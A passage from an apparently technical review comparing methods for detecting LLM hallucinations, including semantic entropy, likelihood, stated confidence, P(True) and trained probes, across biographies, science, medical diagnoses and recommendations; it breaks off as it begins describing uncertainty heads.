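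Giordano and Razniewski's analysis includes errors of both types. One model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977 instead of 1970. Others said Marie-Françoise Plissart was French, though she is Belgian, and Whitmell P. Martin was British, though he was American. Nobody checked whether the models would repeat these errors, but they seem likely to repeat a nationality that fits the person's name.

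In Zhang and colleagues' data, answers about little-known people vary more from sample to sample. They had Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, write biographies of 2,000 people, and drew 20 further samples for each. A language model then judged whether each sample supported a claim, contradicted it or left it out. Excluding samples that left the claim out, an average of 48% contradicted it for little-known (tail) people in the training data, compared with 16% for well-known (head) people. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a threefold difference in hallucination, but they measured disagreement among samples.

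In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat across samples. They gave models short questions from TriviaQA (general trivia) and SciQ (science), took each model's most probable answer, and drew 15 more at a moderate temperature. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They then tested several signals separately on equal numbers of each kind.

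Their consistency signal was semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. If all samples have the same meaning, $H$ is 0. If half the answers are Vienna and half are Berlin, $H$ is 0.69. Low entropy is treated as a sign that a claim is true. The table gives the AUROC for four models on both datasets (eight comparisons), with the average first and the range in brackets.

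| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Token probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free signal in all eight comparisons on inconsistent errors. On self-consistent errors it was usually the worst, and P(True) beat it in seven of eight. The definition of self-consistent errors makes some of this clear reordering inevitable. Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation, so any correct answer that varied a little looked less reliable than they did, which is how an AUROC can fall below 0.5. The other three signals also scored lower on self-consistent errors, and those results are more informative because nothing in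 the definition forces the scores down.

The ranking in a realistic test depends on the mix of errors. Let $s$ be the share of false claims that are self-consistent. AUROC averages over the false claims, so if the true claims stay the same,

$$\text{AUROC} = s\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{repeated}} + (1-s)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{varied}}$$

With the averages in the table, semantic entropy is better than P(True) only when $s$ is below about 0.32, and better than token probability only when $s$ is below about 0.56. The probe is the best of the four signals at every value of $s$. These crossing points come from short answers by models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they won't apply exactly to long biographies.

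Zhang and colleagues' human labels give a rough idea of $s$ in longer answers. Five annotators checked 2,000 claims by Qwen3-14B, mostly from answers to questions rather than biographies, and had to cite an outside source for every verdict. They found 18.6% of the claims false, or about 372. Of the 1,562 claims that fewer than a fifth of the relevant samples contradicted, 5.8% were false. The samples therefore largely agreed on about 91 false claims, a quarter of all the false ones. Counting every claim that fewer than half the samples contradicted raises the share to about 39%. The comparison with Tan and colleagues' results is loose, because they require complete agreement but sample at a lower temperature. Still, shares of a quarter to two-fifths are close to the point where consistency stops outperforming P(True).

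How $s$ changes with popularity is an open question. Random guesses about obscure people would lower it, while stereotyped guesses from a name, or confusion with a more famous namesake, would raise it. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore the ones that consistency checks are worst at finding, and a ranking of the signals from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

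Consistency also gives low scores to some true claims. Among the 291 human-checked claims that at least half the relevant samples contradicted, 22.3% were correct. Zhang and colleagues read the samples for 45 of these and found that in 40 cases the samples did conflict, so the model had produced the right answer but not reliably. Such facts are probably common for minor figures, and a reader who discards flagged claims would lose some of the few correct details in the biography.

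### Likelihood: correct words that look improbable

The probability a model gives a word depends on how many other words could have come next, as well as on whether the model has learned the fact. Zhang and colleagues give the example "born in 1879 in Ulm", which is true of Albert Einstein but made of improbable words. Rare names and exact dates often have low probability even when they are correct.

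Obscure people may pose a further difficulty, because a model that is guessing will lean towards common answers. Suppose the model writes that Varnholt was born in Berlin, a guess it gives a probability of 0.35, and that she died in the village of Worpswede, a fact it has half learned and gives 0.15. The likelihood score then ranks the wrong birthplace above the correct place of death. CCP doesn't necessarily fix this. It removes uncertainty about wording and about which kind of fact comes next, but it keeps the other places of death in the calculation because they contradict Worpswede. If places account for all the probability in both cases, the CCP scores are also 0.35 and 0.15.

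The best available test is HalluEntity, a dataset that Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They took 157 ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues' collection and used the claim labels to mark the exact words that were wrong. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is right but the town is wrong. The dataset's "entities" are short stretches of text, 1.6 words long on average, and include ordinary words such as "he" and "on". It contains 18,785 entities, of which 15% are wrong.

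With probabilities from Llama3-8B, plain likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.57. Its PR-AUC for finding wrong stretches was 0.17, barely above the base rate of 0.15. CCP had the same AUROC but a higher PR-AUC of 0.25. At the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, only 18% of the stretches that likelihood flagged were wrong.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the probabilities behind these figures came from 17 other models that Yeh and colleagues ran on the finished text. Llama3-8B could assign a low probability to a fact that ChatGPT had learned well, or give a wrong date at least as high a probability as the right one. The figures therefore measure how well a second model's probabilities reveal errors. This is a serious limitation, because ChatGPT's own probabilities may have given different results. Larger second models did little better in most cases.

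Two more elaborate scores did improve on plain likelihood. SAR gives more weight to words whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence, and it reached 0.67. Focus reached 0.78. It scores only keywords, adds uncertainty carried over from earlier words, and adjusts each probability for the rarity of the word:

$$\hat{p}(x_j) = \frac{p(x_j)\,\text{idf}(x_j)}{\sum_{v} p(v)\,\text{idf}(v)}$$

Words that occur in fewer documents have a higher inverse document frequency (idf). If Worpswede has three times the idf of Berlin, adjusting for idf triples its probability relative to Berlin's. This directly addresses the problem of rare words, but we can't tell from Focus's overall result how much the adjustment helps. Some of the gain must come from ignoring function words, since the dataset counts such neutral words as correct and Focus assigns them no uncertainty.

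Focus still flagged correct names, including "A Bronx Tale" and "American". "American" is a common word, so rarity can't fully explain this. Names and numbers are also wrong more often than some other kinds of words. In the labeled text, 36.2% of numbers and 30.9% of proper nouns were part of wrong stretches, compared with 11.7% of prepositions and similar words. A score that flags every name will therefore catch many errors but be of little use in deciding which names to doubt.

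Likelihood is also distorted by a word's position in the sentence. It tends to start low and rise as the sentence goes on, even though only 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. In one biography of the footballer Fernandinho, likelihood was lower for "Fernandinho began" than for the later "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Obscure names at the start of a sentence could well make this worse. But Yeh and colleagues do not divide their main results by popularity, so a larger loss for rare people remains a plausible inference from how the score works.

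### Stated confidence: a level that barely moves

If a model's stated confidence followed its knowledge, it would be lower for obscure subjects. The clearest recent test of this uses product recommendations. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four models the recent choices of about 300 users from each of three catalogues: MovieLens (films), Yelp (local businesses) and Amazon's toys and games. The study asked the models for ten more titles, with a confidence from 0 to 100. A title counted as correct if it referred to an item in the catalogue.

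Depending on the model, 97.3 to 99.4% of the film titles existed, but only 39.0 to 50.7% of the toy titles did. Average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across all twelve combinations of model and catalogue. It varied more between models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 72.9 and Mistral Large 84.8) than between catalogues. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films, and they were overconfident about toys by 24 to 43 percentage points.

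Stated confidence also did poorly at ranking real titles above invented ones within each catalogue, which it could have done well despite being so badly calibrated. When Ravikumar discarded titles below a confidence threshold, the rate of invented titles changed by at most 1.65 percentage points across four thresholds.

This experiment scored single titles, not claims in long text. The catalogues also differ in ways other than popularity. Toy listings often have long and irregular names, and a toy that exists but is missing from the catalogue counts as an error. Ravikumar's explanation is that a model asked simply for its confidence rates the recommendation in general, rather than giving the probability that the title is in the catalogue. If so, a more specific question might work better, and asking whether a biographical claim is true is already more specific.

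The method used to match titles to catalogue entries could have reversed the finding. Judged against the human labels, the language model that did the matching erred on 21.8% of the toys, but its false matches and missed matches nearly cancelled out. A common fuzzy-matching rule would have counted 93.8% of the same toys as being in the catalogue, compared with the human annotator's 48.9%. The models would then have looked underconfident about toys.

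Separation was also weak in longer answers. For Qwen3-14B, Zhang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.593 for stated confidence and 0.526 for P(True), measured against their consistency labels. The model preferred "True" as its reply to the P(True) question for 93.8% of the claims. If it would agree just as readily that Varnholt was born in 1912, its agreement with 1921 is not evidence for 1921. A model that has learned little about a person also has less knowledge it can use to reject a false claim about them.

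But on errors the model repeats, Tan and colleagues found that P(True) kept an average AUROC of 0.66, while semantic entropy was no better than chance. P(True) asks the model to judge its answer instead of counting how often the answer recurs. If a model always guesses an obscure person's nationality from their name, asking whether the answer is true might still reveal some doubt.

### Probes: truth or familiarity

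A model's hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its text. SpanUQ, the probe by Zhang and colleagues, uses three adjacent layers just past the middle of Qwen3-14B. It finds the spans of text that express claims and scores each one. Its training set includes biographies, about 30% of which concern little-known people, so unlike the probes of Shelmanov and colleagues, it was trained on many rare names.

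Its results for biographies hardly change with popularity:

| Group | Biographies | Claims | Mean label (share contradicted) | AUROC | Mean error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 52 | 1,386 | 0.293 | 0.953 | 0.111 |
| Torso | 84 | 2,150 | 0.322 | 0.951 | 0.128 |
| Tail | 64 | 1,416 | 0.311 | 0.937 | 0.137 |

The AUROC is 0.016 lower for tail than for head people. If about 30% of the claims in each group are on the uncertain side, the usual formula gives this difference a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.04. The true interval is wider because claims from the same biography are not independent. The data are therefore compatible with no decline, or with one about twice as large as the table shows.

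The mean labels are nearly equal because Zhang and colleagues balanced the test set by uncertainty. In the raw training data, the tail mean was three times the head mean. Balancing helps by giving the probe a similar mix of stable and unstable claims in each group, but it also means the 64 tail biographies are more stable than typical tail biographies, and the 52 head biographies are less stable than typical head ones. The test therefore doesn't directly measure how well the probe would do on typical obscure people.

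The labels are a more serious limitation. They come from the model's own samples, so 0.937 measures how well the probe predicts disagreement among samples. If self-consistent errors (those the model repeats across samples) make up a larger share of false claims about tail people than about head people, the probe could be much worse at finding false claims about tail people even though the figures in the table stayed the same.

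The probe might have learned to recognise how familiar the subject is, and so give low scores to everything in an unknown person's biography. Seo and colleagues' classifier, which used only the question, showed how much a detector can achieve with this sort of shortcut. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons included HaloScope, an earlier hidden-state method that produces one score for a whole answer. When they assigned that score to every claim in the answer, HaloScope still reached an AUROC of 0.834, though it could not distinguish between claims in the same answer. A method that only tells reliable answers from unreliable ones can therefore achieve much of a pooled AUROC, and grouping people into three popularity tiers doesn't remove this effect.

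When one claim in an answer was labeled highly uncertain and another was not, SpanUQ ranked them correctly 94% of the time. In a biography of the actor John Derek, it gave high uncertainty to the invented birth name, birth date and parents, and low uncertainty to correct facts about his career. Familiarity with his name can't explain the difference, because the name is the same throughout.

A probe might still detect the familiarity of each specific association rather than its truth. The training data probably mention Derek's films far more often than his parents, for example. Familiarity would mislead such a probe when a false claim is familiar or a true one is unfamiliar. Self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples, are close to the first case. On these, the probes in Tan and colleagues' tests had an average AUROC of 0.81, down from 0.91 on inconsistent errors. So the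 probes detected something beyond the stability of the answer, but they were clearly worse without that cue. SpanUQ also made the opposite mistake in one biography, giving an uncertainty of 0.85 to a claim about the subject's role in *The Manchurian Candidate* that none of the samples contradicted.

Some of the missing evidence may not be in the model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues gave the answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's states. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, so the second model often had information to add. On SciQ, combining a probe on Qwen2.5-7B with one on Llama3.1-70B raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination used only the second model's states. The larger model seems to supply knowledge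 that the smaller one lacks, which should matter for obscure people. However, the researchers used short trivia and science questions and did not sort them by popularity.

### All four signals on the same claims

Zhang and colleagues also compared SpanUQ with versions of the other signals on Qwen3-14B's answers, using first their own consistency labels and then the human labels. The second comparison uses the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how quickly errors disappear as one discards claims, starting with the most doubtful. A PRR of 0 is equivalent to discarding claims at random, and 1 means discarding every false claim first.

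| Signal | AUROC, consistency labels | PRR, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ (probe) | 0.939 | 0.587 |
| Simpler probe | 0.881 | 0.470 |
| SelfCheckGPT (consistency) | 0.808 | 0.184 |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 0.254 |
| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 0.162 |
| P(True) | 0.526 | 0.140 |

Token entropy, which is related to likelihood, measures how widely the model's probabilities spread over possible next tokens. It scores far below SelfCheckGPT on the consistency labels but above it on the human labels. Both columns measure how well a signal orders the claims, but they use different metrics and samples, so their values are not comparable and the labels may not explain the whole change. Still, this reversal is what one would expect if SelfCheckGPT makes the same errors as the consistency labels.

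Token entropy's new lead over SelfCheckGPT is not firmly established. After each signal was used to discard the most doubtful fifth of the claims, 15.2% of the rest were false with token entropy and 16.1% with SelfCheckGPT, a difference of about 15 claims in 1,600. But SelfCheckGPT's large lead does disappear with the human labels. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to consistency, the signal SelfCheckGPT represents. Zhang and colleagues gave SelfCheckGPT, stated confidence and P(True) one score per answer and copied it to every claim, whereas token entropy and both probes scored each claim separately. Claim-level consistency, which Bouchard and colleagues use, could do better.

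The probes keep their lead under both sets of labels, which is good evidence that they learned more than the quirks of their training labels. Discarding the 20% of claims that SpanUQ ranked most doubtful cut the share of false claims from 18.6% to 10.5%. Even among the 40% it ranked least doubtful, 6.3% were false.

None of these comparisons ranks the four signals separately for each level of entity popularity. Zhang and colleagues state that SpanUQ beats every other method on tail people, but they break down results by popularity only for SpanUQ, and those results use the consistency labels. The human labels also cover too few false claims about tail people to settle the ranking. If the 2,000 claims have the same make-up as the test set, only about 90 concern tail people, and at the overall error rate about 17 of those would be false.

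## From biographies to science and medicine: signals that need no training

Researchers can test a change of subject more easily than a change in popularity, because they can run the same models and signals on a second set of prompts. Bouchard and colleagues did this with five models: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The first set was the 500 biography prompts from Min and colleagues' collection. The second was a new set of 400 prompts asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body and mountains, with 100 prompts for each.

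The rest of the procedure was the same for both sets. The researchers drew ten samples per prompt and used Gemini-2.5-Flash to split and label the claims. They left out subjective claims because these can't be checked against a Wikipedia article.

### Equal accuracy, weaker separation

The table gives single-claim averages across the five models. The last column shows how much of each signal's advantage over guessing (its AUROC minus 0.5) remained on the science and geography prompts.

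| | Biographies | Science and geography | Change | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.72 | 0.71 | −0.01 | |
| AUROC: consistency (entailment) | 0.77 | 0.69 | −0.08 | 70% |
| AUROC: graph-based consistency | 0.77 | 0.69 | −0.09 | 68% |
| AUROC: question-based consistency | 0.63 | 0.57 | −0.06 | 54% |
| AUROC: stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 86% |

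The models were about as accurate on science as on biographies, but every signal separated true from false claims less well on science. A model's accuracy can also change independently of how well a signal separates its true and false claims. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most, from 0.79 to 0.74, but the AUROC of its entailment scores fell by only 0.02. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.73, while its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

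Llama's 0.12 drop in AUROC is too large to be chance. Its two AUROCs come from 7,972 and 9,842 claims. If those claims were independent, chance would rarely move the difference by more than about 0.015. Claims in the same answer are not independent, but even if they all tended to be right or wrong together, that margin would be only roughly 0.07. GPT-4o's change of 0.02 could easily be chance.

The signals ranked in mostly the same order on biographies and science. Entailment and graph-based scoring nearly tied on both, never differing by more than 0.01 for any model. The graph-based scores are slightly inflated because they use whichever of five versions did best for each model. Among those versions, closeness centrality, which scores a claim by how few links separate it from everything else in the network, beat PageRank for all five models on biographies (0.77 against 0.74 on average).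 On science, PageRank was level or slightly ahead for every model (0.684 against 0.676 on average).

Stated confidence declined least from biographies to science, though its scores were lower to begin with. It was about level with question-based scoring on biographies but ahead of it for all five models on science. Its gap behind entailment shrank from 0.13 to 0.07. When Bouchard and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of claims, stated confidence averaged 0.60 in both sets, while entailment fell from 0.69 to 0.62, cutting its lead from 0.09 to 0.02. A model may have more general knowledge for judging a statement about lithium than one about a minor painter, which could explain why stated confidence declined so little.

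Question-based scoring did poorly even on biographies, and the researchers explain why with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The natural question is what her profession was, but she was also a comedian, writer and presenter, so different samples can give different correct answers. The scoring method counts this disagreement as a sign of error. The same problem arises with lithium, which has many uses and properties.

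Bouchard and colleagues describe their AUROCs and calibration as comparable to those in *Atomic Calibration*, an earlier study of single claims. An imperfect signal can still be useful for filtering. On Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, discarding the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of true ones from 0.72 to about 0.90. Filtering improved accuracy for every model in both sets, though by varying amounts, and a cut-off tuned on one set worked almost as well on the other.

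### What could have caused the drop

Obscure topics are unlikely to have caused this result. Bouchard and colleagues chose the 100 entries with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so that there would be enough text to check the claims against. They found little difference between the four categories, so a few obscure nerves can't account for the result, even though a long article doesn't guarantee that a topic is well known and a list of nerves probably runs out of familiar names sooner than a list of mountains. The researchers warn that the signals may behave differently on less documented topics.

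The entailment score penalises claims that the samples leave out without contradicting, such as the one about Varnholt's orchids. If these omissions caused the drop, a score that ignores them should have dropped less.

The non-contradiction score is one minus the probability that the sample contradicts the claim, so it counts an omission as agreement. Its average AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.64, a smaller drop than entailment's 0.08, but it kept only a slightly larger share of its lead over guessing (73%, compared with 70% for entailment). It also remained weaker than entailment for every model on science, which means that omissions still helped identify false claims.

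The other score divides the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities:

$$\frac{p_e}{p_e + p_c}$$

It fell from 0.74 to 0.67 and kept 69% of its lead. In principle this formula ignores omissions, but in practice it turns them into noise, because both probabilities are close to zero when a sample omits a claim. Values of 0.02 and 0.01 give a score of 0.67, and values of 0.01 and 0.04 give 0.20, although both samples omit the claim. A cleaner test would drop such samples, as one of the formulas in *Atomic Calibration* does. On the present evidence, omissions explain at most a modest part of the drop for single claims.

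**Less formulaic content.** Most short biographies give a birth date, a nationality and an occupation, so samples tend to include the same kinds of facts and conflicts are easy to see. A prompt for some facts about a mountain leaves more choice. If that choice made the samples more varied, they should contain more distinct claims. But the original answer and its ten samples together contained 2.9 times as many distinct claims as the original alone for biographies, and 2.6 times as many for science. The comparison isn't perfect, because invented details also add distinct claims, and biographies may contain more of them. Formulaic content should also help more with chemical elements, which all have an atomic number, a symbol and a melting point, than with scientific laws, but results were similar across the four categories, which counts against this explanation.

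**Weaker entailment models.** The NLI model that compares claims with samples might handle technical text badly. Some of the question-based scores compare answers without an NLI model, so they allow a partial check. One checks whether two answers are identical, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.56. Another compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.56. Both lost a larger share of their lead over guessing than the entailment score did, although the shares are imprecise because these scores started close to guessing. The decline therefore doesn't depend on an NLI model. Technical vocabulary also can't explain why mountains gave much the same results as scientific laws.

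Length is a more promising version of this explanation. The science answers averaged 141 words and the biographies 90, so the NLI model had to find support for each science claim in a longer text. The sentence-level results offer some evidence for this. Comparing each sentence with the whole of every sample gave an AUROC of 0.69 on biographies and 0.62 on science, while comparing it only with the most similar sentence in each sample gave 0.62 on both. The whole-sample comparison lost its advantage when the samples got longer. However, two scores that compare pairs of sentences without an NLI model also fell by 0.06 to 0.08, so length can't be the only cause.

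Wikipedia articles might leave out more true facts about nerves than about people, which would make the labels less accurate. But by the formula from Santilli and colleagues, label errors unrelated to the signals would shrink every signal's lead over guessing by the same factor. Instead, stated confidence kept 86% of its lead and question-based scoring kept only 54%. Unless stated confidence truly improved on science, such errors explain a loss of about 14% at most.

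The biography prompts include both famous people and rare names, whereas the science topics all have long articles. Accuracy could therefore vary much more from person to person than from topic to topic, even if the two sets have the same average accuracy. With 500 biographies of similar length, only about one pair in 500 in the pooled AUROC compares two claims from the same biography, so differences between people strongly affect it.

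The AUROC of the popularity score from the earlier example would fall from 0.74 to 0.50 if the share of true claims were the same for every entity. A signal could therefore lose much of its pooled AUROC without getting worse at picking out the false claims within an answer. An AUROC computed within each answer would show whether it had got worse. Results for whole answers offer indirect evidence.

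### Whole answers change the order

Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the claim scores in each answer and calculated the Pearson correlation between this average and the share of true claims. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. The table gives the correlations averaged over the five models.

| Score averaged over the answer | Biographies | Science and geography |
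|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (closeness) | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Question-based non-contradiction | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Non-contradiction with samples | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Entailment beat question-based non-contradiction for all five models on biographies, by 0.08 to 0.32, and lost to it for all five on science, by 0.11 to 0.39. These gaps are large, and the pattern is much stronger evidence of a reordering than any of the small swaps among single claims.

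The researchers suggest that averaging may compound the noisier claim scores on science. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because averaging over 28 claims cancels most of the noise that is independent from claim to claim. Question-based scores were also the worst at separating true from false single claims, so noise should have hurt them most, yet they did best on whole answers.

Errors shared by all the claims in an answer fit the pattern better, and omissions can produce such errors. Suppose a model can produce 200 true facts about lithium but only 40 about a particular nerve, and each sample includes 28 of them at random. A true claim about lithium would then appear in 14% of the other samples, and a true claim about the nerve in 70%. Even if every claim were correct, the average entailment score would be far lower for lithium, while a non-contradiction score would be the same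 for both answers. The effect is probably weaker in biographies, because most samples start from the same few basic facts.

Smaller variation in accuracy among the science topics probably doesn't explain why entailment did so much worse on whole answers. It would have lowered the correlation for every score, but the correlations for both non-contradiction scores barely fell.

Omissions that depend on the size of the topic must also affect the results for single claims, because AUROC compares true claims with false ones, and almost every such pair comes from two different answers. A true claim about lithium could easily score lower than a false one about the nerve. But within one answer, a claim that most samples repeat may still be more likely to be true than one that appears only once. This would explain why entailment was still the best of the three sample-comparison scores for single claims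 on science, even though it did badly on whole answers. It doesn't explain why the non-contradiction score also got worse on single claims, so there must be at least one other cause.

The whole-answer results include the study's only likelihood score, the average token probability adjusted for length. (Shelmanov and colleagues computed likelihood scores for single claims in eight subjects.) On biographies, its correlation with accuracy was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, behind entailment at 0.68 and 0.56. On science, it matched entailment for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.50, and was slightly ahead for GPT-4o, at 0.27 against 0.23. For the two Gemini models, its correlation on biographies was only 0.03, so the model that supplies the probabilities can affect how well likelihood works more than the subject does.

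### Scientific questions with a final answer

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers to science and mathematics questions on a much larger scale, using 685,000 responses from 12 models. The questions ranged from factual recall to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens for the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 for GPQA. The models reasoned at length, but the researchers scored only the final answer, so the results apply to whole answers and not directly to the claims made along the way.

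For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options separately, reasoning ten times about whether that option was correct. A response's consistency score was the share of the ten responses that reached the same verdict. If seven responses called an option correct and three called it wrong, each of the seven scored 0.7 and each of the three scored 0.3. For arithmetic questions, the score was the share of responses that reached the same number.

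Only consistency was well calibrated. The other three signals failed in different ways:

- Stated confidence clustered at a few high values. In models tuned to follow instructions, it showed no relation to accuracy. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models did somewhat better on GPQA and SciBench, a set of college-level science problems.
- P(True) was close to 1 for many models, whether or not the answer was correct.
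- CCP fell towards zero for nearly every response, because the researchers multiplied the scores of all its tokens. Even if every token scored 0.99, the product would be about 0.06 for 286 tokens and practically zero for 2,403.

The failure of CCP has little bearing on single claims, because a claim is only a few words long and the product CCP calculates for it doesn't shrink to almost zero. Müller and colleagues also attribute the failure to incorrect NLI judgements. A single wrong judgement can dominate the product, and this could happen with claims too.

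The success of consistency is less decisive than it looks, because the scoring of multiple-choice questions gives it an advantage that stated confidence and P(True) don't have. If the majority is right in 80% of the cases where the verdicts split seven to three, then responses scoring 0.7 are right 80% of the time and those scoring 0.3 are right 20% of the time. The two accuracies always add up to 100%, because the minority is right exactly when the majority is wrong. The calibration plot will therefore slope upwards whenever the majority is usually right, even if a nine-to-one majority is no more reliable than a six-to-four one.

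Consistency was also well calibrated on the arithmetic questions, which don't have this exact symmetry because they have more than two possible answers. The overall conclusion probably holds for questions with a single final answer. It's harder to apply to an encyclopaedia-style text about lithium, which has no final answer to compare.

The benchmark also judges signals by their calibration. Müller and colleagues report AUROCs, which measure how well a signal separates true claims from false ones, but don't use them to judge the signals. Stated confidence can therefore be poorly calibrated here and still have an AUROC of 0.62 for single claims on science.

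In another experiment, the researchers had up to 20 models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and used the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. Many instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on one letter, whatever the question. Calibration error was much higher on GPQA and a set of mathematics problems than on MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall.

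The pattern varied by developer. Among models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out, while gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did not. Müller and colleagues think differences in training are the likely reason, but they couldn't test this because the developers don't disclose how they trained the models. The ranking of signals on the same science questions may therefore change with the model.

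### Medical diagnoses

In medicine, the ranking changed from one dataset to another. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods on diagnoses by Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1: 10 based on token probabilities, 13 on consistency and 4 on the model's assessment of its own answer. Each method scored a whole diagnosis, without splitting it into claims. The cases came from three sources:

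- DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset, which the researchers turned into conversations between doctor and patient (171 cases);
- MediTOD, a set of real conversations (231 cases);
- MedQA, a set of case reports from medical licensing exams, with the answer options removed (181 cases).

The self-assessment methods separated correct from incorrect diagnoses best on DDXPlus and MediTOD but did poorly on MedQA, where the consistency methods did best. Individual methods also varied a lot. With Llama-3.1, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA but 0.50 on DDXPlus, no better than guessing. If each case counts once, an AUROC from 171 cases has a margin of about ±0.08, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

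All three datasets are medical, so a change of subject can't explain the reordering. But MedQA consists of written reports, while the other two consist of conversations. Exam questions also tend to include the details needed for the diagnosis, while a real patient may leave some out. Either difference could matter as much as the move from biographies to medicine.

Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for each family's weakness. Medical terms are long, so a model splits them into several tokens. In one wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", the model was uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but the remaining four were almost inevitable after that. The average token probability was 0.754, which looks fairly confident. This should also happen with single claims that contain technical names, because averaging over many predictable tokens hides the uncertain one.

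Consistency can fail because some diseases are much more common than others. If a patient reports only a fever, flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has seen flu far more often in training may answer "flu" in every sample. The available information doesn't justify that answer, much like guessing a nationality from a person's name. The researchers illustrate both problems with examples but don't measure how often they occur, so we can't tell how much of the reordering these problems explain.

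The benchmark also tested whether confidence rises as the model receives more information. The researchers gave the models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each case, and both models' accuracy rose at a roughly steady rate. They correlated accuracy with confidence across these levels. The table shows five of the methods for Llama-3.1.

| Method | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
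| CCP | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Share of samples with the most common answer | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Stated confidence | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| P(True), as the share of "True" replies | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Each correlation is based on only six points, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the differences among the high values are very weak evidence that stated confidence is the most dependable signal. A score can also correlate highly because it rises steadily as the model reads more of the case, even if the model can't tell which of its diagnoses are wrong. The AUROCs are more relevant to detecting errors, and by that measure stated confidence did poorly on MedQA despite its correlation of 0.97.

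The wording of the request also mattered, so a result for stated confidence from one prompt may not hold for another. With GPT-4.1, asking directly for a confidence score gave correlations of at least 0.98 on all three datasets. Asking the model to consider several candidate answers first reduced the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.59.

A diagnosis can also be correct without enough evidence to support it, a problem that hardly arises with biographies. For example, a model might correctly diagnose food poisoning from stomach pain and a fever, but these symptoms also fit appendicitis, so a careful doctor would want to know more before relying on the answer. Ren and colleagues argue that a medical confidence score should be low in such a case. That is a sensible goal for a consultation, but it differs from detecting false claims. A signal designed for it could have a lower AUROC because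 it gives correct diagnoses low scores.

Their own method, MedConf, follows this idea. It retrieves medical texts about the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms, and has the model mark each one as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient said. The model then turns these marks into a score from 0 to 100. On DDXPlus with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 above the average of the other 27 methods. That average includes methods no better than guessing, so MedConf's lead over the best of the 27 must be smaller. The retrieved texts also give MedConf information that the other methods don't have.

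None of this shows how the signals would rank on individual claims in a long medical answer. A reply about appendicitis might name the condition correctly but give the wrong dose of a drug, and a single score for the diagnosis would miss the error. The closest evidence comes from tests by Bouchard and colleagues on claims about 100 nerves, where the signals performed much as they did on elements, laws and mountains. Those claims are mostly about anatomy rather than treatment, and the topics have long Wikipedia articles.

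## Trained probes on new subject areas

The signals in the previous section need no labelled claims, so they aren't fitted to one subject in advance. A probe is trained on labelled claims, so it may learn patterns specific to their subject. A probe trained on biographies might learn a general sign of uncertainty in the model's activations, which should work equally well on claims about cities. But it might also learn that birth dates and parents' names are often wrong, which would be little help with cities.

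### How the uncertainty head works

Shelmanov and colleagues call their probe an uncertainty head. It scores a claim in five steps:

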